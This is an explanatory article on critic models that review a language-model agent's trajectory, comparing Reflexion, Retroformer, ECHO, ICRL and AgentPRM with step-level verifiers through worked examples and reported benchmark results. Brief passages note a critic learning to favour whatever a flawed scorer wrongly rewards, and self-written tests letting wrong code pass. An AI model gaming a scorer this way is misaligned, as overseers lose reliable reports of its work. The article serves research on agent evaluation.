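# Global critic models: reviewing a language-model agent's whole trajectory to revise its plan

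## What a global critic is and how it differs from a step-level verifier

A global critic is a language model that reads what an AI agent has done on a task, judges the work against the task's goal, and returns feedback that the agent can use to change its plan. The agent is also a language model. It works over many steps, using tools such as web search or a command line and reading what each tool returns. Long tasks can fail even when every step looks reasonable. An agent may drop a requirement from the opening request, repeat a search that has already failed, or make a string of sensible purchases that together cost too much. Global critics are meant for such failures. The usual alternative is a step-level verifier, a model that judges one action at a time, mostly with a score, although the two categories overlap.

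### The agent loop and the record it leaves

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt, the text the model takes as input. The model outputs either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool request. Each prompt therefore contains the one before it, with new material at the end.

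The trajectory is the complete record of one such run, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and everything the tools returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent can report that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A critic that reads only the trajectory has to infer the outcome.

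A prefix is the part of a trajectory up to a given step. In the notation of Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, slightly shortened, the prefix at step t is

sₜ = (x, a₀, o₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, each a is an action and each o is the observation that came back. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this prefix. Because the draw is random, two runs from the same prefix can end differently. A run from a given prefix to the end of the task is a continuation, and the share of continuations that succeed is a natural measure of how well the agent stands at that point.

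Models accept only a limited length of input, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, as Bolin explains. From then on, the agent's prompt no longer contains the full trajectory, and a critic that receives only the current prompt can't read all of it.

The plan is the agent's intended route from the current prefix to the goal. In Codex, the model writes its plan down with the update_plan tool; an agent without such a tool may have a plan only in its reasoning text. Following the plan is different from reaching the goal. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) contains instructions for a judge of plan adherence to give a high score to an agent that follows a flawed plan perfectly and a low score to one that gets the right result by ignoring its plan. A global critic instead judges against the goal, so it can find fault with the plan itself.

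### Scores and written critiques

An outcome reward model scores a finished attempt as a whole. A process reward model scores intermediate steps, usually after training on examples with a label for each step. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) writes these scores as r(x, y) and r(x, y₁:ₖ), where x is the prompt, y is the complete response, and y₁:ₖ is its first k tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Under this definition, even the process score covers everything up to token k, not just a single step.

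What a step score means varies. In mathematical reasoning it has typically meant correctness: is this line of the derivation right? *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a definition that looks ahead instead,

rₖ = P(correct final answer | q, s₁, …, sₖ)

where q is the question and s₁ to sₖ are, in this formula, the single steps so far. For agents the forward-looking version fits better. An action that seems unproductive may be exactly what the agent needs in order to explore, as Polezhaev and colleagues point out, and "correct" or "faulty" is then a poor label for it. Outcome scores avoid that problem and have others. They arrive late, they cover a long piece of work with one number, and, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes, they can reward an attempt that contains errors but happens to end in the right answer.

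A score also does nothing by itself. To profit from one during a task, the harness has to generate several candidate actions, or several whole attempts, and keep the one that scores highest. A critique works by another route. It is written feedback that names a problem and usually suggests what to do about it; Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, build theirs from those two parts, an assessment of a proposed action and a suggested revision. In the simplest arrangement the harness appends the critique cₜ to the prefix, and the agent draws its next action from

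aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ, cₜ)

where π is the agent's distribution over actions. This requires no search. The catch is that the critique changes only what the agent reads. Yang and colleagues warn that agents often struggle to work such advice into their decisions and can be inflexible about discarding an earlier plan. Picking the top-scoring action asks nothing of the agent's comprehension.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes generative process reward models, which write a critique of a step and then turn it into a score. If the harness passes on only the score, the agent never receives the critique.

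### Four design choices

Most critics can be told apart by what they read, what they return, when they speak, and which model fills the role.

A critic can read one step, the trajectory so far or the finished trajectory. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests one version of a critic that receives the task and the agent's changes, and another that also receives the trajectory behind those changes. A critic that reads many steps may still judge them one at a time. The reviewer in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) receives the whole conversation so far but judges only a single step. The supervisor in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reads a complete attempt, then labels each step as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

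The simplest output is a number. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model grade entire trajectories on a 20-point scale and averages the grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, to get a continuous score for ranking attempts. Like a global critic, this model reads the whole trajectory, but it returns a score, as a reward model does. The coding verifier in *SWE-Critix* (2026) returns a verdict on whether the agent completed the task, together with a rationale. Advice also proposes a change, and a replacement action supplies the new step itself. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), one kind of message contains code that the agent must run unchanged as its next step, while another combines a critique with a corrected step.

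A global critic can review an agent's work at any point from before its first action to after its last. *PreFlect* (2026) has a reflector examine each plan before the agent carries it out. *OneDayAgent* (2026) checks the final product once the agent has assembled it, and uses the description of any defect to repair the faulty part without restarting every subtask. Reflexion, the early template for verbal feedback, reviews a failed attempt and carries the lesson into the next one. Polezhaev and colleagues study three rules for when a critic gives feedback during a task: at one step drawn at random from a set window, at each step with a fixed probability, or when the agent calls the critic as a tool. An intervention is any message, rollback or replacement action that a harness imposes on a running agent.

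Critics also differ in which model they use. If the critic is the same model as the agent, its output is self-critique, even when it runs as a separate process with its own prompt, as the reflector in *PreFlect* does. The critic can also be a different, stronger model. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) compares a model's reflection on its own predictions with a critique from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can also train a critic for the job. If they keep the agent frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change while the critic trains, any gain has to come through the critic's feedback. A critic may also have tools. The one in *From Uncertainty to Action* works in a copy of the agent's environment and is instructed to check the work against the live state of the apps without changing anything. A critic with this access can look up whether the reservation exists.

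### A trip on a $1,000 budget

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return flight and three nights in a hotel for at most $1,000 in total, and every booking allows free cancellation. The agent finds two suitable flights, at $620 and $520, and books the $620 one because it leaves at a better hour. It then books a hotel at $140 a night, or $420 for the stay. A verifier that looks at each action alone checks that the dates match and that the price is below $1,000. Both purchases pass, even though together they cost $1,040.

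Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPlanning*, distinguish local constraints, such as the amenities a hotel must have, from global ones, such as cumulative cost, which restrict the whole solution. Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, put the same point as a formula. Let each component k of a travel system make a decision xₖ that satisfies its own limits, at a cost of cₖ(xₖ). The combined plan still has to satisfy

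Σₖ cₖ(xₖ) ≤ B

where B is the shared budget, and nothing about the separate decisions guarantees that. Here 620 and 420 each lie below 1,000 and their sum does not. One tempting repair is to divide the budget in advance, which keeps the checks local. But allow $500 for each purchase, and the check rejects the $520 flight as well, although that flight and the hotel together cost only $940.

A global critic that reads both bookings can point out that the flight and hotel cost $1,040 together, which is $40 over budget, and advise the agent to keep the hotel but replace the flight with one at $520, for a total of $940. The critic can thus revise an earlier action as well as the latest one. The $620 flight leaves $380 for the hotel, or about $126 a night, so if no acceptable hotel costs less than $140 a night, the agent has to change the flight. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) treats this as a basic difficulty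 of planning trips, because flights and lodging use up much of the money early, and early choices can make later ones infeasible.

Checking a mathematical proof can also require going back to earlier sections. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), many agents work on a proof, and a global verifier reads the finished argument as a whole. When one section wrongly relies on another, the verifier has to identify both sections.

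Timing matters in the trip example as well. If the first fare were non-refundable, the critique would be useful only before the agent paid, because following it after the purchase would bring the bill to $1,560.

### What a step-level verifier can do with the same trip

Many step-level verifiers also read the prefix, so the comparison so far is unfair to them. At the hotel step, the prefix already contains the $620 flight, and a verifier that keeps a running total would reject the hotel. *SymStep* (2026) does this kind of checking on logic puzzles, testing each new deduction against those it has already accepted. A process reward model that predicts eventual success, such as the one in *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), could lower its score at the hotel step, say from 0.7 to 0.2, without an explicit budget rule. An exceptionally good one would have marked down the $620 flight at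 the start, but it would have had to predict hotel prices that the agent had not yet looked up. A review after the hotel search has those prices in the record.

A global critic and a step-level verifier differ in what they judge and what they return to the agent, not in how much they read. A step-level verifier judges the hotel booking and returns a low score. The harness can use that score to try other hotels, and if one costs $120 a night, the trip comes to $980 and no critique is needed. If every hotel costs $140 or more, all the candidates score badly, and the scores don't identify the flight as the problem. A search could still go back to the flight step and branch from there if the harness can restore the earlier state. Polezhaev and colleagues list less need for such branching and replay as one advantage of written feedback, since both can require substantial resources in interactive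 environments.

A global critic judges the agent's whole trajectory and returns a reason and a proposed change. Step-level critics that write text fall between a global critic and a step-level verifier. The reviewer in *Beyond Corrected Actions* must give the correct action for any misstep, but its instructions limit it to the current step. If the agent were planning a trip, this reviewer could more easily write "choose a cheaper hotel" than "go back and change the flight".

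### When whole-task review helps, and when critique helps at all

A critic's advice can also be wrong. In the version of the trip with the hotel at $120 a night, the agent has a valid booking for $980. A critic that mistakenly counts a fourth night gets a total of $1,100 and advises the agent to cancel the flight. If the $520 flight has sold out by then and the $620 one does not come back on sale, following the advice turns a success into a failure.

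One question in this field is when reviewing a whole trajectory works better than checking single steps. This is hard to measure because scoring sixteen candidate actions and adding one critique take very different amounts of computation. Polezhaev and colleagues favour written feedback for agents but do not claim that it is better than scores in general. They note that such a comparison would need matched procedures and computing budgets.

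Whether critique helps depends on two rates. The recovery rate is the share of tasks the agent would fail alone that succeed when the critic intervenes. The disruption rate is the share of tasks the agent would complete alone that fail when the critic intervenes. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks alone, a critic that turns 8 of the 20 failures into successes has a recovery rate of 40%. If it also turns 8 of the 80 successes into failures, its disruption rate is only 10%, but the agent still completes 80 tasks.

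## Reflexion, Retroformer and ECHO: reviewing a finished attempt before the next one

The simplest time to review an agent's work is after it has failed. The critic can read the complete trajectory, its advice can't disturb a run that is going well, and the agent starts over with the critique in its prompt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of this loop. Retroformer, ECHO and ICRL use the same loop and train parts of it.

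### The Reflexion loop

Reflexion has an actor, which is the agent itself, an evaluator, which decides whether an attempt succeeded, and a self-reflection model, which writes the critique. One round goes as follows:

1. The actor works on the task from the beginning and leaves a trajectory.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory. If it counts as a success, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and its earlier notes, and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead.
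4. The harness adds the note to a memory, which usually holds only the last one to three notes so that the prompt stays short.
5. The harness resets the environment, and the actor starts again with the memory in its prompt.

No model's parameters change. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks carried out with text commands, one agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. The reflection included the lamp's location on desk 1 and advice to go there first. On its second attempt, the agent needed three actions.

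The evaluator differed between benchmarks. On ALFWorld, it was either a language model or a hand-written rule under which an attempt failed if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one. For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and ran them.

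### What the reflections gained in 2023, and where they failed

On ALFWorld, a GPT-3 agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials, 22 percentage points ahead of the same agent without reflections. That baseline also got a fresh start after each failed trial, but it stopped improving between trials 6 and 7. On 100 HotPotQA questions, reflections raised the score of a GPT-4 agent with a search tool from 39% to 51%. In a separate test with the relevant articles already in the prompt, a written reflection added 8 points to the gain from seeing the last trajectory. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4 rose from 80% to 91%. On 40 hard Leetcode problems, it went from three solved (7.5%) to six (15%).

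On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to the tests the model wrote for itself. Of the MBPP solutions that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and the loop stopped on them too early. But stopping early can only prevent an improvement. A score below the baseline suggests that the loop also replaced correct solutions with wrong ones. It had many opportunities to do so, because 59% of the MBPP solutions that failed the model's tests were correct.

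An experiment on 50 hard Rust problems measured the effects of tests and written reflection separately. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It also solved 60% with tests but no reflection, 52% with reflection but no tests, and 68% with both. The 8-point differences from GPT-4 alone are only four problems each, but the results suggest that the loop needs both tests and reflection. Without tests, the model couldn't tell when its code was already right and went on to make harmful edits.

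StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with and without Reflexion. Reflexion also brought no real gain on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four trials. They found the reflections unhelpful and concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that require very varied exploration.

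### The credit-assignment problem

A useful reflection has to identify the decision that caused the failure. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this is called the credit-assignment problem. An ALFWorld attempt may contain 30 actions, but the success signal only shows whether the whole attempt succeeded.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for the decisive error, which it defines as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure. A prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also requires that the agent could have succeeded without this particular error. If later steps only repeat or amplify a mistake, the blame goes to the step where the mistake began.

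These rules can be hard to apply. The $1,000 trip goes over budget at the hotel booking, though fixing it may require a different flight. But the agent booked the flight before it knew any hotel prices, and under the *TRAJDEBUG* prompt, the preferred step is the first one where the agent had enough information to act correctly. A critic could reasonably blame the flight, the hotel, or the decision to pay for anything before checking both prices. The last is probably the most useful lesson for the next attempt.

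Failed trajectories are easy to collect because a program can check the outcome. Finding the decisive error in them takes costly expert labelling, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* notes, so there is little data to train a critic on directly. Models' own diagnoses are a doubtful substitute. In *My FAULT* (2026), a model divides a fixed amount of blame among the steps of a failed attempt. The step it blamed most matched a separate judge's choice of decisive step in only 82 of 300 failed attempts. In one of the 82, an agent looking for lettuce in ALFWorld checked five places, went back to the fridge it had already searched, and then kept revisiting old locations until the end. The model put about 82% of the blame on the return to the fridge.

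### Retroformer: training the model that writes the reflection

*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) shows how a poor diagnosis can make the Reflexion loop fail. In one HotPotQA question, the agent had to name the Teen Titans spinoff series in which a certain actress had voiced a role. It answered "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go!", but only the second is a spinoff. An untrained model then reflected on the attempt and proposed the same sequence of searches as the new plan, and the agent repeated its mistake.

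Retroformer avoids the need for labelled errors by judging a reflection by its effect. The agent, GPT-3 or GPT-4, stays frozen. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters writes the reflections, and its reward for a reflection yᵢ on attempt i is

r(xᵢ, yᵢ) = Gᵢ₊₁ − Gᵢ

where xᵢ is the prompt with the failed trajectory and its score, and G is the total reward of an attempt. HotPotQA gives partial credit for overlapping words, so the double answer above earns about 0.75. A reflection that leads to the correct answer then has a reward of 0.25, and one that leads to the same answer again has a reward of zero. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so that a change in score comes mostly from the reflection.

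For HotPotQA they collected 3,383 reflections, of which only 1,084 improved the next attempt. They first trained the small model to imitate the helpful ones. They then trained a reward model to tell better reflections from worse ones, and finally used a policy-gradient method, which makes outputs with high reward more likely and outputs with low reward less likely. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

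where r is now the reward model's score, π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference copy of it, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from that copy. During use, the small model writes several reflections and the harness keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

| GPT-3 agent, success rate | HotPotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 34% | 62.7% | 33% |
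| Reflexion, 1 retry | 42% | 76.9% | 35% |
| Reflexion, 4 retries | 50% | 84.3% | 35% |
| Retroformer, 1 retry | 48% | 97.8% | 34% |
| Retroformer, 4 retries | 54% | 100% | 36% |

The training made a large difference on ALFWorld, where one retry with a trained critic beat four with an untrained one. It made little difference on HotPotQA, where ordinary Reflexion achieved 16 of the 20 points gained, or on WebShop, where the trained critic finished one point ahead. Yao and colleagues concede that written feedback is probably not the best method for WebShop.

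Retroformer never trains the agent. *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization* (Feng, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trains both the agent and the reflecting model, using the same reward as Retroformer for the reflecting model. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the agent completed 82.8% of ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt and 97.0% after reflection and retries. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without a reflecting model completed 80.6%, so most of the advantage came from the later attempts. With a 13-billion-parameter model on HotPotQA, the jointly trained agent did worse on its first attempt than the agent trained alone, at 58.0% against 61.9%.

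### ECHO: a critic that changes along with the agent

When the agent is also learning, a fixed critic's advice becomes outdated. Early in training, agents struggle with basic interaction, and general advice helps. Later they fail through poor planning or subtle mistakes, and the same advice is redundant or misleading. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this critic staleness in *No More Stale Feedback*. To look for it, they collected failures from early, middle and late training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose each one, and mapped the diagnoses by similarity. On WebShop and on DeepSearch, a question-answering task with a search tool, the dense clusters of diagnoses shifted substantially between phases. On ALFWorld and on SciWorld, a simulator for scientific experiments, the phases overlapped more, but the most common failures still changed.

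ECHO trains the critic and the agent on the same attempts. For each task, the agent makes a first attempt, which an external scorer grades. The critic reads the task, the rounds of interaction and the official score, which it is instructed to treat as final. It returns at most two brief, high-level suggestions and no praise. The harness samples eight critiques of the same attempt, and the agent makes one new attempt with each. The new prompt contains the task and the critique but not the old trajectory, so the critique is the agent's only information about its first attempt.

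ECHO then compares the eight critiques with one another, and does the same for the eight attempts. This is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that subtracts the group's average reward from each result and divides by the spread. A critique's reward depends on the first score s₀ and the new score s₁:

r = ln( (1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η) ), with η = 0.1

Retroformer's formula gives the same reward for a rise in score from 0.10 to 0.15 as for one from 0.90 to 0.95. Here, by contrast, the first rise earns about 0.05 and the second about 0.29, so the critic has a stronger incentive to find the last flaws in nearly correct work. A critique that lowers the score gets a negative reward.

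The table gives scores for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that served as both agent and critic.

| Training method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 | 70.57 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 | 69.55 |
| ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 | 77.85 |

Training with a frozen critic was on average slightly worse than training with none, mainly because of a large loss on SciWorld. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B, where full ECHO raised the mean from 74.14 to 79.03. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too heavily on advice that no longer fitted. But the comparison may not isolate staleness. Their description suggests that the critic was frozen from the start of training, in which case it had also never learned to critique. The WebShop curves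 are better evidence for staleness, since the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later.

Replacing the logarithmic reward with the plain difference in scores also lowered performance by 2 to 4.3 points. Li and colleagues explain that the logarithm should matter most on WebShop, where scores are closest to the maximum. The 7B results fit that explanation, but with the 4B model, performance dropped more on SciWorld than on WebShop.

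The critiques became more specific. On WebShop, the share of fine-grained critiques rose from 13% to 42%, even though the prompt asks for high-level suggestions. Training took 11% to 25% longer than plain GRPO. The agent and the critic still learn from the same scorer, so if the scorer is wrong, the critic learns to favor whatever the scorer wrongly rewards.

### ICRL: keeping the benefit when the critique is gone

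An agent that trains with critiques in its prompt may learn to depend on them. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training one model as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The critic's reward is 1 if the next attempt succeeds. Otherwise, it is the change in the solver's score.

When a critique leads to a better attempt, the training procedure deletes the critique from the prompt and trains the solver on the attempt as if it had worked unaided. Some tokens in that attempt make sense only in the light of the deleted advice, so each token's update gets a weight,

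wₜ = π(yₜ | q, y<ₜ) / π(yₜ | q, c, y<ₜ)

where q is the task, c the critique, yₜ the token and y<ₜ the tokens before it. If the solver would choose a token with probability 0.60 after reading the critique and 0.06 without it, the weight is 0.1. A token that is equally likely either way has a weight of 1, and a cap limits the weights above that. The method is cautious as a result. The solver learns least from the moves it would hardly ever have tried alone, which may include the most valuable ones. The average weight did rise during training, as more of the corrected behaviour became likely without help.

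Without a critique at test time, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 57.8% on six agent benchmarks and scored 75.3% on mathematics, compared with 52.8% and 68.3% for GRPO. Much of this gain comes from using critiques in training at all, since an earlier method, Critique-GRPO, scored 56.6% and 73.3%. In a separate comparison, removing the weights lowered the average from 69.8% to 67.8%. With prompting alone, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 62.9% on the agent benchmarks and completed 97% of the ALFWorld tasks. GPT-3 had needed up to 12 trials of Reflexion to complete the same share.

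The critic remains useful after training. With one critique and a revision, the solver went from 90.5% to 95.0% on ALFWorld and from 76.0% to 78.5% on WebShop. With Qwen3-32B, a critic four times the size, it reached 94.5% and 80.0%. Qwen3-32B's critiques averaged 527 and 418 tokens, while the trained critic's averaged 57 and 94. The 90.5% and 76.0% come from single attempts, so part of the rise may be due to the second try.

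### Resets and success signals

All these systems assume that the agent can start again. ALFWorld can be reset to its opening state, but an agent can't unsend an email or get a refund on a non-refundable fare. Where a reset is impossible, the agent needs a simulator or a critic that advises during the attempt. ICRL partly avoids this problem because the resets can happen during training, after which the agent can work in a single attempt.

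The loop also needs a signal that shows when an attempt has failed. If that signal is always right, the disruption rate must be zero, because the agent never revises a success. On HotPotQA the signal came from the answer key, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have. The MBPP and Rust results show how the loop can do harm when the signal is poor or missing, as it usually is in self-critique.

The signal may even produce much of the improvement credited to the written reflection. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) puts earlier attempts and their numerical rewards into the prompt, with simple instructions and no written critique. This beat Reflexion and Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, on number puzzles, creative writing, science tasks and competition mathematics. Performance fell when the rewards were absent. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) disputes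 the explanation. Its experiments suggest that models use such rewards much like labels on examples, and that the gains depend on the kind and form of the trajectories in the prompt. It also warns that accumulating failed attempts may not lead a model to explore. In that case, a critique that proposes a different route can still help, as it did in the Rust experiment, where tests alone brought no improvement.

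### Equal attempts and equal cost

An agent that fails half the time will often succeed on a second try without advice, so a fair baseline needs as many attempts as the agent with the critic. Reflexion gave its baselines retries, but on HotPotQA they didn't recover a single failed question, which made any gain seem to come entirely from reflection. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), the agent without reflections did improve with retries, from 36% on the first trial to 50% on the fifth. The agent with reflections led by one or two points on trials 2 to 4 and finished at 49%. Reflection helped more on ALFWorld, where showing the stored notes on about three-quarters of the retries raised average success over all trials by 7.1 points compared with never showing them (95% interval 0.9 to 13.3).

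This makes Retroformer's table harder to interpret. Its first row has no retries, and with the agent's temperature at zero, a plain retry would mostly repeat the first attempt. The zero temperature isolates the effect of the reflection, but it leaves out a simple baseline, an agent that samples with some randomness and retries without reflection.

ECHO tests its agent with and without the critic. Late in WebShop training, eight fresh attempts scored on average 0.23 points above the first attempt without critiques and 7.54 points above it with them, so the critiques did improve the typical attempt. But the average of eight unguided repeats should be close to the original score on any task. Extra attempts help when one of them succeeds and the harness keeps it, and the test doesn't compare the best of eight unguided attempts with the best of eight guided ones. The critic had also read the official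 score. Lin and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison by giving the GRPO agent retries too. It improved only gradually, while their own agent went from 76% to over 83.5% on WebShop.

Methods given the same number of attempts can still use different numbers of tokens, since reflections take tokens to write and to read. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every token each method generated and gave repeated sampling the same budget. Self-inspection did worse in all 18 comparisons that involved it. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion with forced retries were 3.6 to 10.1 points behind. Retries were forced because the original Reflexion never started one on the smallest model. These results put the burden of proof on claims that reflection helps, but they come from small models on reasoning problems, so they don't settle what happens with a strong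 agent in an environment that reports real failures.

### Feedback Friction: accurate advice that models don't use

Part of the problem is the model that receives the critique. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of nearly ideal feedback models could use. When a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback after reading the correct answer, the worked solution where one existed, and all earlier attempts. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback. The model then tried again, up to ten attempts in all. The experiment covered nine tasks and five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

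Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, which was the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Jiang and colleagues then used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors that the two Claude versions still made after the last round. In 63% to 100% of these errors, depending on the task, the model failed to act on clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of these labels. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told that those options were wrong.

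The content of the feedback still mattered. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with the detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. However, this critic had access to the solution, which few critics have.

More randomness in later rounds helped little. Discarding answers that the model had already tried helped more, but not enough to reach the target. Jiang and colleagues found no link between getting stuck and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. They suggest training as the most promising remedy, and ECHO's results give some support to that idea. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the WebShop agent had resolved the issue named in the critique in 75% of cases early in training and 95% late in training. On SciWorld the late figure was 90%,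 but the average gain in reward was only 3.8 points, so an agent can follow nearly all the advice it gets and still improve only a little.

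## AgentPRM, Critique-Guided Improvement and CAST: judging one step at a time

A step-level verifier judges each action as the agent proposes it, so the harness can stop a mistake before it does damage or later steps build on it. A review of the finished attempt would come too late to stop the agent from sending a mistaken email, for example. For each action, AgentPRM returns a score, Critique-Guided Improvement returns a written revision, and CAST returns a verdict with reasons.

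### Stopping errors early

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a simple check of this kind in an agent system that works alongside a human user. Developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent can scroll a page without approval, but it always needs the user's approval to upload a file. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user.

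An early error can make a whole task fail. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions by moving step by step through a graph of facts. Three search methods performed equally well when forced to start with a correct step, but all three failed when forced to start with a tempting but wrong one.

Judging single steps also lets training reward the correct steps in an attempt that fails. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent trajectories as correct, neutral or incorrect. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, 47% of the steps in failed attempts were correct, and 8% of the steps in successful attempts were incorrect. Training that rewards or penalises the attempt as a whole penalises those correct steps and rewards those incorrect ones.

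### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi and colleagues give two web-browsing examples of why "correct" is a poor label for an agent's steps. An agent that clicks the wrong link can return with the back button and still complete the task, so the mistake wastes only a step or two. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page and log in, which looks like a move away from the goal.

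AgentPRM, their process reward model, therefore predicts how the rest of the task will go. (An earlier and different method, in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), has the same name.) Xi and colleagues define the promise of an action as the expected outcome after taking it,

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ r | sₜ, aₜ ]

where r is the final reward, between 0 and 1, and the average runs over the agent's possible continuations. Progress is the promise of an action minus the average promise of the actions the agent might have taken at that point. In their tasks, an action always has the same effect and the reward arrives only at the end, so progress reduces to the change in promise from one step to the next:

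A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of posting its comment. A wrong click lowers the chance to 55% and the back button restores it, so the two steps have progress of −0.05 and +0.05. Opening the log-in page raises the chance to 70%, so it is a good step.

AgentPRM outputs only one number, its estimate of promise. Progress is part of the training loss, which penalises errors in the estimate and, with equal weight, errors in how much it changes between neighbouring steps. A perfect estimate of promise would already be higher for the log-in page, because it takes into account the rest of the task, so the second term probably helps the model learn that estimate. Performance dropped when Xi and colleagues removed this term.

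### Where step labels come from

To learn promise, the model needs a label for every step, and human labels are expensive. *StepWiser* (2025) describes the human annotation behind PRM800K, a set of labelled mathematical solutions, as generally infeasible for larger and more varied datasets. For agents, Fan and colleagues recruited annotators with computer science training, tested them, and gave them official solutions and three models' labels for reference. Two people labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of steps. In a sample, a separate group working without the models' labels matched the final labels on 84.1% of steps.

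Monte Carlo sampling replaces the annotators with computation. The agent runs to the end of the task several times from the state after a step, and the results determine the step's label. *SCAN* (2025) and the Monte Carlo baseline that Xi and colleagues tested both count a step as correct if at least one of these continuations succeeds. This rule is lenient. Suppose an agent makes a bad mistake, after which it succeeds only 10% of the time. With 16 continuations, as in Xi and colleagues' baseline, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, so the mistake would usually be labeled correct.

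The labels also depend on which model produces the continuations (*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, 2026). A continuation can also reach the right answer through invalid steps (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026). In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) observed that training on automatic labels had so far brought only limited gains.

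AgentPRM gets its labels from complete attempts, 16 for each training task, without any extra runs from the middle. The label for a step is

Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁

where Mₜ is the model's current score for step t, γ is a discount factor and λ is 0.95. All rewards before the last step are zero, so each δ is essentially a change in score. The label starts from the score of the previous step and adds the changes that followed, with later changes counting for less. The last step's label is the real outcome, and over repeated rounds of training this information spreads back to earlier steps. The method is a form of temporal-difference learning, in which a model learns partly from its own later predictions. Monte Carlo labels required 1.9 times as many sampled tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions.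 They also gave worse results, by 5.5 and 1.5 points in the widest search.

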